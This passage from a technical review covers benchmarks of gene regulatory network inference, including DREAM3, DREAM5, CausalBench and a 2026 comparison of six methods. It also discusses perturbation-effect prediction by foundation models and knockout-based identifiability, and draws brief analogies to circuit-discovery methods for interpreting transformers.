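The function f_i ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the current mix of transcription factors switches the gene on. The constants m_i and r_i set how fast the cell makes RNA and protein, and the two λ terms set how fast each decays. A knockout sets m_i to zero, and a knockdown halves it.

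Each team received the RNA levels measured after knocking out and knocking down each gene, one at a time, and time series of the network recovering from larger disturbances. The organisers added random noise to the data and withheld the protein levels, since most real experiments don't measure them. The genes had labels such as G7, so nobody could look up the answers.

The teams had to rank every possible edge from most to least likely, so they did not have to choose a cut-off. A 10-gene network has 90 possible edges and a 100-gene network has 9,900. The organisers scored the lists without knowing which methods had produced them.

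The organisers scored a list by working down from the top and tracking precision and recall. Precision is the share of the edges so far that are real, and recall is the share of all the real edges that have appeared so far. If seven of the first ten edges are real and the network has 14 edges, precision at that point is 0.7 and recall is 0.5. The area under the curve of precision against recall, or AUPR, is 1 for a perfect list. For a random list it is roughly the share of possible edges that are real, which was about 0.013 in a 100-gene network with 125 edges. The organisers also used AUROC, the area under a similar curve, which plots the share of real edges found against the share of absent edges wrongly included. It is about 0.5 for a random list.

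Because a random list does better on some networks than on others, the organisers converted both areas into p-values. They generated 100,000 random lists and used them to estimate how often chance would do at least as well as the team had. The final score was:

score = −½ · log₁₀( p_AUROC · p_AUPR )

Each p is the geometric mean over the five networks of one size. A score of 2 means a p-value of 1 in 100, and each further point means a p-value ten times smaller. The score measures how confidently we can rule out guessing, so a list can score very highly on a large network and still contain many wrong edges.

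### A simple method won DREAM3

Twenty-nine teams submitted 390 networks. Marbach and colleagues found that 11 of the 29 methods were, on average, not significantly better than random guessing. Most methods also had a precision below one half. Inexperience may explain some of the failures, but well-known researchers finished at every level of the ranking. The top four teams on the 100-gene networks all had p-values below 10⁻³⁰, so the data contained enough information to do better.

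The general type of method didn't predict success. The top five teams used correlations, information theory, Bayesian networks and models of how expression changes over time, and teams that did no better than chance used all of these too.

Yip, Alexander and colleagues (2010) won on all three network sizes with the method described in *Improved Reconstruction of In Silico Gene Regulatory Networks*. They first estimated how much the expression measurements varied by chance. If a gene changed by clearly more than that when another gene was knocked out, they predicted an edge between the two. To keep real effects out of the noise estimate, they set aside the pairs that seemed to show one, measured the noise in the remaining pairs, and repeated the process. They also fitted equations to the time series, but these contributed little. In one 50-gene network with 173 edges, the knockout step found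 100. The next five steps, which relied mostly on the time series, found only 23 of the other 73.

An even simpler method, the z-score described earlier, would have done about as well. Marbach and colleagues applied it to the knockout data alone in the supplement to their paper. It would have come second on the 10-gene networks, first on the 50-gene networks and joint first on the 100-gene networks. The team that came second on the 100-gene networks reported in its paper, *DREAM3*, that all the methods it tested did best when they used only the knockout data. The team added that biologists can rarely knock out every gene, and that removing a gene reveals nothing if the gene was already inactive.

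The winning method still made many mistakes. In a 100-gene network from *E. coli*, its first 410 predictions included 101 of the 125 real edges, but the other 309, about three in four, were wrong. The AUROC for the same network was nonetheless 0.948, close to the maximum of 1, because 309 wrong edges are a small share of the 9,775 pairs without an edge. Many wrong edges were to be expected, since Yip and colleagues did not try to separate direct from indirect regulation.

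Marbach and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated methods lost because their assumptions were wrong. The winners assumed the noise followed a bell curve, which was true, and in their knockout step they assumed nothing about how several regulators combine. Many other teams assumed a simple rule, such as adding up the regulators' effects. That rule did not fit the many simulated genes whose regulators reinforced one another. A sophisticated method with correct assumptions should beat the z-score, but the teams had no way to know which assumptions were correct.

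### Three kinds of systematic error

To see where the methods went wrong, Marbach and colleagues looked at small patterns of three genes in the 50-gene and 100-gene networks. They compared the ranks of the edges in each pattern with the ranks of similar edges in the whole network. Three errors stood out:

| Error | True wiring | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A → B → C | Adding a shortcut, A → C |
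| Fan-in | A → C ← B | Ranking A → C or B → C too low |
| Fan-out | B ← A → C | Adding an edge between B and C |

The winning method, from Yip and colleagues, was especially prone to cascade errors. In one 10-gene network, G1 suppresses G4, and G4 suppresses G9. Removing G1 therefore makes G4 suppress G9 more strongly, and G9's expression falls. The team's top ten predicted edges wrongly included direct activation of G9 by G1 and omitted the real edge from G4 to G9. The other nine predictions were correct.

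Fan-in errors arise because one regulator can hide the loss of another. In a second 10-gene network, G3, G8 and G10 all suppress G7. When G3 was knocked out, the other two still suppressed G7, so G7 rose too little to stand out from the noise. The time series gave evidence of G3's effect, because G7 rose while G8 and G10 were still high. The problem is worst when any one of several regulators is enough to keep a gene switched on, since no single knockout then has much effect.

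Marbach and colleagues expected every method to make fan-in errors, but the large differences between methods surprised them. They expressed each edge's rank as a confidence from 100% at the top of the list to 0% at the bottom, so random guessing would give a median of about 50%. On the 100-gene networks, the fourth-placed team gave a median confidence of 97% to edges that were their target's only input, but 46% to edges into genes with nine regulators. The winning team was the only one whose confidence stayed fairly high for genes with many regulators.

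Fan-out errors come from mistaking correlation for regulation when two genes, B and C, share a regulator. Knockouts should help avoid this error, since removing B leaves C unchanged. The teams that came second, third and fourth on the 100-gene networks all tended to make it.

Prill and colleagues found that many teams made the same mistakes. Of the 98 absent edges that the most teams wrongly predicted in one 100-gene network, 51 were either shortcuts in a cascade or links between genes with a shared regulator, compared with 920 of the other 9,677 absent edges. The real edges that none of the ten best teams found tended to have weak knockout effects and to lead to genes with many regulators. Better algorithms might not have helped much with such edges, because the knockouts revealed so little about them.

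### DREAM5 and the problem of unstable rankings

Even within DREAM3, a team could do well on one contest and badly on another. The team that came second on the 10-gene and 50-gene networks came 15th on the 100-gene networks, where it was barely better than chance. Prill and colleagues also compared the 50-gene contest with a similar one from the year before and found that the teams with high scores in the earlier contest did not score highly in DREAM3. The earlier networks contained feedback loops, and the earlier data had no added noise. Some teams may also have changed their methods.

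DREAM5 tested whether the rankings of methods would hold across species. Daniel Marbach also led this analysis, published in 2012, with a largely different group. They compared 35 methods, 29 submitted by teams and six standard ones added by the organisers. The contest used real data from *E. coli* and yeast as well as a simulated network. The organisers hid the names of the genes and species but told the teams which genes were likely to be transcription factors. They also included *Staphylococcus aureus*, another bacterium, but did not score the results because too few of its edges were known.

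| | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible regulators | 195 | 296 | 183 |
| Genes | 1,643 | 4,297 | 5,667 |
| Expression measurements (microarrays) | 805 | 805 | 536 |
| Source of the "correct" edges | The simulation | 2,066 edges with strong experimental evidence | Binding data and DNA sequences conserved by evolution |
| Best methods | TIGRESS and another Lasso method | GENIE3 and a method based on analysis of variance | Two methods that each combined several approaches |

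Several teams clearly beat the widely used methods ARACNE and CLR, but the winners differed between datasets. GENIE3 and the method based on analysis of variance had the best overall scores, yet they ranked first only on *E. coli*. Someone with data from a new species therefore could not have reliably picked the best method in advance. Averaging the teams' rankings was more reliable in both contests. A laboratory test of 53 new *E. coli* edges from such an average supported 23 of them.

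Methods from the same family also varied widely in performance. In the overall ranking, regression methods ranged from third best to fourth worst, even though several used the same Lasso regression. Unlike the worst ones, the best ones repeated the regression on many resamples of the data, which guards against the unstable choice of regulators described earlier. Bayesian network methods did worse than average, perhaps because their searches take too long to repeat many times.

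Related methods did tend to predict similar edges and make similar mistakes. The clearest example involves the feed-forward loop, in which A regulates C both directly and through B. The three-part example from the previous section has this wiring, and deleting its A→C edge leaves a simple cascade. The loop and the cascade are hard to tell apart from expression data because A, B and C rise and fall together in both.

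Regression methods tend to leave out A→C, because A adds little to the prediction of C once B is in the model. This is correct for a cascade (A→B→C) but wrong for a feed-forward loop, in which A also regulates C directly. Methods based on correlation or mutual information judge each pair of genes more or less separately and tend to include A→C, so they do better on loops and worse on cascades. In DREAM5, Marbach and colleagues found this trade-off across the main families of methods. A method's score therefore depends partly on how many cascades and loops the network contains.

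Knockouts improved some predictions and made others worse. DREAM5 had far fewer of them than DREAM3. Only 67 of about 800 *E. coli* measurements and 3 of about 540 yeast measurements came from experiments that deliberately altered a transcription factor. Methods that used the record of which factor was altered were better at finding its targets and at working out which of two transcription factors regulates the other. But they predicted more false direct links in cascades, because a knockout also affects genes further downstream. Drug treatments, environmental changes and time series were also informative, but less so than altering transcription factors.

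The methods did worse on yeast than on *E. coli* or the simulated network. Most assume that a transcription factor's RNA level rises and falls with the expression of its targets. Marbach and colleagues found that this was true in *E. coli* but not in yeast. They suggest that yeast cells do more of their regulation after making RNA, which expression data don't show. The list of known yeast edges was also less complete, so some correct predictions may have been counted as wrong.

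### Limits of simulations and gold standards

The z-score did well in DREAM3 largely because of how the organisers built the simulation. Prill and colleagues point out that the networks had no feedback loops and that the simple noise suited the method. Knocking out a gene changed its direct targets a lot and more distant genes only a little, so treating every large effect as direct was a reasonable guess. That guess may fail in a complete network, since indirect effects vastly outnumbered direct ones in the larger simulations by Aguirre and colleagues. Yip and colleagues themselves expected indirect regulation to cause more trouble in networks with thousands of genes. DREAM3 is therefore better evidence that knockouts are useful than that indirect effects can be ignored.

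The organisers drew somewhat different conclusions about real cells. Marbach and colleagues argue that methods that did badly in DREAM3 would probably do even worse in practice, because the teams had cleaner and more complete data than biologists usually have and the simulation left out several layers of regulation. But Prill and colleagues warn against dismissing a method because of a low score. A well-respected algorithm they ran on the DREAM3 data did no better than chance, because it needed linked genes to vary together across many conditions, a signal the data hardly contained. Such a method could still be useful on data that suit it. A low score is therefore a reason to check a method's assumptions against the data before using it.

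Real data avoid the simplifications, but the right answers are uncertain. In DREAM5, the organisers ignored predictions about genes with no known edges. For the remaining genes, they counted any unlisted edge as absent, so a method could lose points for predicting a real edge that nobody had discovered yet.

The known *E. coli* edges also fit expression data poorly. *E. coli gene regulatory networks are inconsistent with gene expression data* (Larsen, Röttger and colleagues, 2018) compared the network with a large collection of expression data. The correlation between transcription factors and their targets was only modest, and it was positive even for factors that suppress their targets. The network fitted the directions of expression changes no better than random networks did. The listed edges may still be right, since a factor's RNA level may be a poor guide to its activity. But the results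 suggest that a method can score above chance in *E. coli* by detecting associations without capturing what the regulators do.

In yeast, the choice of evidence can change which edges count as correct. The main DREAM5 results used edges with evidence of binding, but the organisers also considered lists based on deleting transcription factors. These two kinds of evidence often disagree. *Functional redundancy of transcription factors* cites a comparison in which knocking out a yeast transcription factor affected only 3% of the genes it binds. *Low overlap of transcription factor DNA binding and regulatory targets* (2025) reports the same mismatch in yeast. A method could therefore predict the effects of knockouts well and still score poorly against a list based on binding.

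Researchers who have no such list often test a few of a method's top predictions in the lab. Prill and colleagues show why this can mislead. On one 100-gene network, the winners' first few predictions were wrong, but their precision then rose to about 0.7 and stayed there far down the list. The runners-up began with several correct edges, and then their precision fell sharply. A test of the top few predictions would have favoured the runners-up, even though their list was much worse overall. Their list might still suit a biologist who wants a handful of edges to study, but not one who wants a map of the whole network.

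The scores also count every missed edge against the method. Siegenthaler and Gunawan (2014), in *Assessment of Network Inference Methods*, object that the data may not contain enough information to determine every edge. They propose first working out which edges can be inferred from the experiments, then accounting for this when scoring a method.

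## Have larger knockout screens and newer methods done better?

The real data in DREAM5 included few knockouts, but Perturb-seq screens now perturb thousands of genes. If a shortage of interventions had been the main obstacle, methods should now recover gene networks much more accurately. The best newer methods make good use of the extra data, but there is still little evidence that they find direct regulation in real cells.

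### CausalBench

Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025) introduced a test suite called CausalBench in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*. It uses the screens by Replogle and colleagues in the leukaemia (K562) and retina (RPE1) cell lines. Together, the screens include over 200,000 cells in which the experimenters had knocked down a known gene. Chevalley and colleagues kept only knockdowns that reduced their target's expression by at least 30% and changed the expression of at least 50 genes. That left 622 target genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1.

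Nobody knows the true network in either cell line, so CausalBench scores a predicted network against cells the method hasn't seen. One score is the mean Wasserstein distance. For each predicted edge A→B, it compares B's expression in cells where A was knocked down with B's expression in control cells. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the values in one group would have to move to match those in the other. A high mean indicates that the predicted edges tend to have large effects.

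A method could get a high mean by predicting only a few obvious edges, so the second score, the false omission rate, measures what it missed. Chevalley and colleagues sample pairs of genes with no path from A to B in the predicted network, then test whether knocking down A changed B anyway:

false omission rate = false negatives / (false negatives + true negatives)

A false negative is a pair where B did change, at a significance level of 5%. Unrelated genes sometimes pass this test by chance, so even a perfect network would not score zero.

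CausalBench also compares the predictions with databases of known interactions. The F1 score for this comparison is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives the results for some of the methods, with K562 first and RPE1 second:

| Method | Uses knockdowns? | Mean Wasserstein distance (higher is better) | False omission rate (lower is better) | F1 against databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
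| GES | No | 0.160 / 0.148 | 0.185 / 0.136 | 0.013 / 0.019 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 / 0.144 | 0.182 / 0.137 | 0.023 / 0.030 |
| GRNBoost | No | 0.132 / 0.123 | 0.122 / 0.104 | 0.175 / 0.069 |
| DCDI, standard version | Yes | 0.183 / 0.185 | 0.182 / 0.133 | 0.049 / 0.059 |
| Guanlab, top 5,000 edges | Yes | 0.386 / 0.350 | 0.142 / 0.088 | 0.223 / 0.257 |
| Mean Difference, top 5,000 edges | Yes | 0.442 / 0.384 | 0.134 / 0.078 | 0.168 / 0.240 |

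GES is the version of GIES that ignores interventions, so comparing the two shows how much GIES gains from the knockdowns. The two were almost level on both statistical scores, and GIES agreed only slightly better with the databases, although in theory it should gain a lot. More generally, Chevalley and colleagues found that established methods that used the knockdowns did no better than those that ignored them.

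One reason is that GIES, DCDI and several other methods could not handle all the genes together, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and ran the methods on each group separately. A method run this way cannot detect that two genes in one group share a regulator in another. Chevalley and colleagues also suspect that methods such as DCDI perform worse because they rule out feedback loops.

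The last two methods in the table came from an open contest in 2023 that required entrants to use the knockdowns. Mean Difference is the simple subtraction described earlier, and Guanlab trains a classifier on pairs of genes. Both clearly beat the established methods on the Wasserstein score. They also improved when Chevalley and colleagues gave them more knockdowns, but most of the older methods did not. In K562, the top 1,000 edges from Mean Difference had a mean Wasserstein distance of 0.458 with a quarter of the knockdowns and 0.590 with all of them. As in DREAM3, one of the simplest ways to use the knockouts was among the best.

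### Why these scores favour total effects

Mean Difference has a built-in advantage on the Wasserstein score. It ranks edges by the difference in mean expression, and the Wasserstein distance between two sets of expression values is always at least as large as the difference between their means. Mean Difference therefore selects edges by nearly the same quantity that CausalBench measures in the held-out cells.

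That quantity is a total effect. Suppose the true network is a chain, A→B→C, in which A is 1, B is twice A, and C is 1.5 times B. Knocking out A lowers B by 2 and C by 3, and knocking out B lowers C by 3. The correct network has a mean distance of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. Adding the false shortcut A→C raises it to (2 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.67. The false omission rate doesn't change, because the correct network already contains a path from A to C. A method that correctly removed the shortcut would therefore score lower.

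Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish a direct edge from a longer path, but they expect direct effects to be stronger. That is plausible on average, but strong indirect effects could still outnumber strong direct ones, as indirect effects did in the simulations by Aguirre and colleagues. In one group of genes that help build the cell's protein-making machinery, Mean Difference recovered likely interactions that Guanlab's shorter list missed. It also linked several of these genes to the gene RUVBL1, links that Chevalley and colleagues think are probably indirect.

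The databases are a more independent check, but they don't settle the question either. They mainly record which proteins bind each other or work together, not whether one gene regulates another. Chevalley and colleagues also removed any listed link for which the knockdown had no detectable effect. In K562, this left 39% of the links from a curated list of protein complexes and 16% of those from DNA-binding experiments. The filter makes the list specific to the cell line, but it also means every remaining "correct" link shows a total effect.

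### PSGRN and other reported gains

*PSGRN* (2026), by Song, Deng and colleagues, has since described the Guanlab method in full. The method, now called PSGRN, starts by guessing that two genes are linked if their correlation is above 0.1. For each pair, it then takes the average expression of both genes in control cells and in cells where the first gene was knocked down. It trains a classifier to predict the guesses from these four averages. The classifier can't reproduce the guesses perfectly, and the hope is that its predictions will be more accurate than the guesses. PSGRN keeps the 1,000 or 5,000 pairs that the classifier scores as most likely to be linked.

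Song and colleagues found that the 1,000-edge version of PSGRN had a mean Wasserstein distance 29.5% higher than that of MixScale, another recent method, in K562 and 42.7% higher in RPE1. Mean Difference did slightly better than PSGRN on the statistical scores in K562. When checked against the databases, PSGRN had 20–45% higher precision than both Mean Difference and a simple test for changed genes, and much higher recall. The gap between Guanlab and Mean Difference was narrower in Chevalley and colleagues' evaluation.

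PSGRN can also make predictions about genes that nobody has knocked down, which Mean Difference can't. When Song and colleagues withheld some knockdowns completely, PSGRN's edges for those genes had more than twice the mean Wasserstein distance of GRNBoost's. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes another way to handle missing knockdowns, which is to add a model's predictions of their effects to the data. Running the best contest methods on the enlarged data significantly improved the false omission rate.

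These are real improvements in finding pairs of genes where one affects the other, but it is less clear that they help find direct edges. Song and colleagues tried a version of PSGRN that prunes triangles of linked genes, as methods such as ARACNE do to remove indirect links. Pruning slightly raised the Wasserstein distance but lowered the F1 score against the databases. They conclude that it removed biologically supported links. But a database of proteins that work together will include many pairs that don't regulate each other directly, so correct pruning could also have lowered the F1 score.

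### Six methods on simulated and real cells

In a November 2026 benchmark, Sprengel and Velten tested methods on simulated networks, where they knew every edge, and on a real screen. They included GIES, DCDI, Mean Difference, GRNBoost2 and AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated data to output a gene network directly. They ran a sixth method, Bicycle, which allows for feedback loops, only on the real cells.

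They scored the simulated results with F0.5, which combines precision P and recall R but gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

A method with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with the two values reversed scores 0.55. Giving precision more weight suits gene networks, where a method can easily find most of the real edges by predicting far too many.

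The easiest simulations had 10 genes, five edges, a knockdown of every gene and no measurement noise. On these, AVICI scored 0.92, DCDI 0.90, Mean Difference 0.80, GIES 0.76 and GRNBoost2 0.53. With only five simulated datasets, the differences between the top four are within the margin of error. GRNBoost2, the only one of these methods that ignores which gene was knocked down, was clearly worse. AVICI and DCDI became competitive only with about 2,800 cells for 10 genes, or 4,400 for 40 genes.

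Larger networks were harder for some methods. Sprengel and Velten also simulated networks of 40 genes and 40 edges, in which a few genes regulate many others, as in real cells. GIES scored only 0.30 on these. DCDI did best without measurement noise, followed by AVICI with an AUPR of 0.83.

To imitate the noise in real sequencing, Sprengel and Velten then replaced the exact RNA levels with random counts and set some counts to zero, as happens when sequencing misses a molecule. Mean Difference and GRNBoost2 were hardly affected, but DCDI and AVICI got much worse. GIES was now best on the 10-gene networks, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.92. On the 40-gene networks, Mean Difference was best, with an AUPR of 0.62. Versions of DCDI designed for noisy counts did better than the standard one, but on the larger networks the best of them had a precision of only 0.46 and a recall of 0.45.

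The real data came from a screen of melanoma cells taken from patients. After quality checks, it covered 221 knocked-out genes, with an average of 160 cells for each. Sprengel and Velten measured the overlap between two methods' networks as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. On 40 genes chosen for their good data, the highest overlap was 28%, between two versions of DCDI. On all 221 genes, which only some methods could handle, no two networks overlapped by more than 4.8%. For two networks of 1,000 edges each, a 4.8% overlap is about 92 shared edges.

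The networks may disagree partly because they differ in size, since a small network can't overlap much with a large one. But two networks that both contained most of the true edges and few false ones would have to be similar. With an overlap below 5%, at most one network in any pair can be close to the truth, and we can't tell which from the overlap alone.

Mean Difference usually scored highest on the melanoma data. The scores included the Wasserstein distance from CausalBench and a measure of whether the genes that changed after a knockout were the ones downstream of the knocked-out gene in the predicted network. Sprengel and Velten warn that such scores can confuse indirect effects with direct ones and can miss weak regulation. In denser simulated networks, they had seen Mean Difference add false edges between genes that were only indirectly connected. Its lead on real data therefore doesn't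 show that it predicts the wiring most accurately.

The scoring doesn't fully explain Mean Difference's lead, because the method also won on the noisy 40-gene simulations, which were scored against the true edges. Those networks averaged only one edge per gene, so they may have had fewer indirect effects than a real cell. Still, a method that doesn't separate direct from indirect effects can beat one that was designed to separate them but does it poorly.

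### Predicting the effects of new knockouts

A related test can be scored without knowing the true network. A model predicts how a cell's gene expression will change after a perturbation absent from its training data, rather than which edges the network contains, and researchers can check the prediction directly. Many of the models tested recently are foundation models, which are trained on the expression profiles of millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks.

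Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with some very simple alternatives. They first used data in which experimenters had increased the expression of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple alternative was to add up the two single effects:

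ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here y is expression on a logarithmic scale. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum, which works well because most effects add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested 124,000 cases in which two genes might jointly affect a third in a surprising way, and detected about 5,000 such effects. The sum can't predict any of these, so a more complex model could have been useful here. But none of the deep models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the control cells.

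When predicting the effects of perturbing single genes that they had not seen perturbed, no deep model consistently beat a small linear model or the average expression across all the perturbations in the training data. Training on other perturbations helped, and a linear model trained on knockdowns in one cell line gave the best predictions in another. Pretraining on millions of ordinary cells added little.

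Other researchers blame the usual scores. Many perturbations cause similar changes, so predicting the average change every time can score well while giving no information about any particular gene. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes scores that don't reward such averages and a training method that discourages models from predicting them. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the negative results largely to the scores, not the models. But *Systema* tested three established models on ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well.

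Results from November 2026 are still mixed. The deep model in *OCCAM* (2026) came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 when simple baselines were included. It was the best at telling perturbations apart. But in one cell line that was new to the models, all five deep models had errors in expression level at least ten times as large as those from predicting the average control cell. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear baseline beat every deep model tested on data from Replogle and colleagues. The changes predicted by GEARS, a widely used model, had a correlation of only 0.076 with the measured changes.

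### Circuit tools applied to models of the cell

Two of these foundation models, Geneformer and scGPT, are transformers. Researchers can therefore apply circuit discovery tools to them, in the hope that a model trained on tens of millions of cells has learned which genes regulate which. Ihor Kendiukhov tested this in three studies in 2026, checking the results against the K562 knockdowns.

The first, Kendiukhov (2026), *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, treated strong attention between two genes as a predicted edge and tested whether these edges predicted which other genes would change after each knockdown. Attention in Geneformer had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for ordinary correlation. Ranking genes by how much their expression varies overall gave 0.881, although that ranking is the same for every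 knockdown and so contains no information about which genes regulate which. Adding attention to a predictor built from such simple properties of each gene did not improve it.

Kendiukhov also ablated the attention heads whose edges best matched known regulation. Removing the top 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads had no significant effect on the predictions, while removing 20 random heads made them slightly worse. Without the random-head comparison, a researcher could have spent a long time studying heads that looked "regulatory" but did not matter for this task.

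Attention might be the wrong place to look, so the second study, Kendiukhov (2026), *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Depending on the model and layer, 29–59% of the features had a significant match in a biological database, for processes such as cell division or DNA repair. But when Kendiukhov checked 48 transcription factors against the knockdown data, only three produced a response in the features for their known targets. Training the autoencoder on more tissues raised this to five.

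The third study, Kendiukhov (2026), *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ablated features one at a time and recorded which later features changed. This gave 96,892 edges across four experiments. In each experiment, at least half of the edges between labelled features joined features that shared a biological label. When Kendiukhov converted the edges into predictions about genes, 56.4% had the right direction of change after a knockdown, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The predicted and measured sizes of the changes were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.038. For 6% of the knocked-down genes, the predicted targets were significantly more likely than other genes to respond, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

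These results don't show that the circuit tools failed. An ablation shows what the model computes, and the model may have learned which genes are active together without learning which one controls the other. Kendiukhov reaches this conclusion in all three studies. Converting features to genes may also have lost information, because it used only the ten most active genes for each feature.

However, the tracing method, like a gene knockout, measures total effects. In one example, a DNA damage feature in layer 0 affects another in layer 5, which affects a cell division feature in layer 17. Ablating the layer 0 feature also changes the layer 17 feature, and Kendiukhov describes this as a direct connection that skips layer 5. But the effect could have travelled through the layer 5 feature. This may be the cascade error that many DREAM3 teams made. In a transformer, researchers could check by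 holding the layer 5 feature at its original value during the ablation.

### Baselines and planted circuits

The success of simple baselines in biology suggests some checks for circuit research. Gene variance probably did well in Kendiukhov's test because some genes respond to almost any knockdown. A language model may likewise have components that matter for almost any task. Researchers could rank components by how much their outputs vary on ordinary text, ignoring the task, and build a circuit from the top of that list. If this circuit were as faithful as one of the same size from a sophisticated method, the method would have revealed little specific to the task. Researchers could also compare the method's circuit with random circuits of the same size or circuits found for an unrelated task. None of the gene studies tried this on language models, so they don't show how well such baselines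 would do there.

Some researchers test circuit methods on small models in which they have planted a known circuit. Sprengel and Velten's results suggest that the method that does best on these models may not do best on real ones. DCDI and AVICI did best on clean simulated cells, but not on more realistic data. This was partly because of measurement noise, which neural networks don't have. But GIES did worse on larger networks with a few dominant genes even without added noise, and Sprengel and Velten think AVICI did poorly on real cells because those cells differ from its training data. A language model differs from a small model with a planted circuit in both size and structure, so similar reversals are possible. Circuit researchers can detect them more easily than biologists can, because they can patch individual edges in the real model and compare a method's scores with the measured direct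 effects.

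## When can knockouts determine the wiring at all?

If two different wirings would produce exactly the same measurements, no algorithm can tell them apart. A network is identifiable when the data and the assumptions leave only one possible wiring. Whether knockouts make a network identifiable depends on which genes the experimenter knocks out and how much the experimenter assumes about how genes respond.

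### Two wirings with the same knockout table

Suppose that gene A activates gene B, and B activates gene C. A may also act on C directly, with an unknown strength c:

B = 0.8A

C = 0.5B + cA

The network is a chain if c = 0 and has an extra direct edge from A to C if c = 0.3. Lowering A by one unit lowers B by 0.8, which lowers C by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The direct edge lowers C by a further c, so the total effect of A on C is 0.4 in the chain and 0.7 with the extra edge.

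| Gene lowered by one unit | Gene measured | Fall if c = 0 | Fall if c = 0.3 | Any change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A | C | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes |
| B | A | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | A or B | 0 | 0 | No |

Only the size of A's effect on C differs between the two wirings. With noisy data it is easier to tell whether a gene changed than by how much, so many analyses keep only the last column, which is the same for both wirings.

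Lowering A while holding B at its normal level would show whether the direct edge from A to C exists, because C would fall by 0.3 if it does and stay the same if it doesn't. Biologists can rarely hold a gene's expression constant, but they can remove B. In cells without B, removing A changes C only if the direct edge exists.

### Bounding all the networks that fit

*Ensemble Inference and Inferability of Gene Regulatory Networks* (Ud-Dean and Gunawan, 2014) works out what this ambiguity means for larger networks. Its algorithm, TRaCE, starts from a yes/no table of which genes each single-gene knockout affects. It returns two networks that bound what the true network could be, rather than one best guess.

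The upper limit is the transitive closure, which has an edge from each gene to every gene it can reach. With perfect data, the knockout table is the transitive closure of the true network. The lower limit is the transitive reduction, which leaves out every edge between genes that are also connected by a longer path. In the example, the closure has all three edges and the reduction has only A→B and B→C, so A→C is uncertain.

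In a network without loops, each uncertain edge can be present or absent without changing the knockout table, so the number of networks that fit doubles with every uncertain edge. A chain of ten genes has nine edges but 45 effects in its table, which leaves 36 uncertain edges and about 69 billion networks that fit. In a network with loops, the direction of the edges can also be uncertain. If A activates B, B activates C and C activates A, each knockout changes both other genes, and the same would happen if the loop ran the other way.

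Double knockouts help by cutting indirect paths, as removing B does in the example. But if A also affects C through a fourth gene, D, removing B leaves that path intact. To test the direct edge, an experimenter would have to remove both B and D, then compare cells with and without A.

Ud-Dean and Gunawan simulated random networks with error-free results for all single-gene and double-gene knockouts, but 64% of the 10-gene networks and 76% of the 100-gene networks had uncertain edges. In networks with a few highly connected genes, the figures were 79% for 10 genes and 75% for 100. Their algorithm could usually recover networks with fewer edges than genes, but the known networks of *E. coli* and yeast have two to three times as many edges as genes. For the *E. coli* network, which has 3,758 edges, 3,351 edges remained uncertain after error-free single knockouts and the 100 most informative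 sets of double knockouts.

Missed effects can make the data look more conclusive than they are. One of the 100-gene networks from DREAM4, the contest after DREAM3, has 176 edges. Perfect data from single knockouts would leave 546 possible edges uncertain. With the noisy expression data that Ud-Dean and Gunawan simulated, only 136 were uncertain. About 400 of the 639 knockout effects had gone undetected, and TRaCE tends to rule out an edge when an effect is missing. It wrongly ruled out 44 of the 176 real edges. Repeating the measurements would not solve this problem, because about 90% of the missed effects across the five DREAM4 networks involved fan-in, where a gene's other regulators compensate for the one removed.

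### Signs and better-chosen knockouts

The direction of a change can also reveal a direct edge. Suppose c = −0.7, so that A represses C directly. Lowering A then raises C by 0.3, although the path through B alone would lower C. A must therefore affect C by another route, and with only three genes that route has to be the direct edge. *TRaCE+* (Ud-Dean, Heise and colleagues, 2016) builds this reasoning into the algorithm by treating an edge as uncertain only if a path through one other gene could explain its sign and, optionally, its strength.

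Signs do not always help. If c = −0.4, the two routes cancel, so lowering A leaves C unchanged. A yes/no table would then wrongly suggest that A has no effect on C.

A 100-gene network has 4,950 possible double knockouts, but Ud-Dean and colleagues found that only a small fraction resolved any uncertain edges. They therefore used a second algorithm, REDUCE, to choose the knockouts. For each uncertain edge, REDUCE searches for a set of genes whose removal would cut every indirect path between its two genes, and favours experiments that test many edges at once. After repeated rounds of simulated experiments, only one candidate remained for each of the five DREAM4 networks. TRaCE+ needed up to 19% fewer experiments than TRaCE to reach this point.

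Some of these experiments removed three or four genes at once, which is easy in a simulation but could kill a real cell. The last remaining network also contained mistakes, mostly from the initial single knockouts, where compensation had again hidden real edges. The later rounds tested only uncertain edges, so they could not correct mistakes about edges the algorithm had already accepted or ruled out.

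### Recovering direct effects from the sizes

The yes/no table records 0.4 and 0.7 the same way. If effects are exactly proportional, the subtraction from the earlier three-part example gives c = 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Matrix inversion does the same calculation for a whole network. Let W hold the direct effects and T the total effects, with each gene's effect on itself set to 1. In a linear network without loops, T = I + W + W² + …, where I is the identity matrix. This sum equals (I − W)⁻¹, so:

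W = I − T⁻¹

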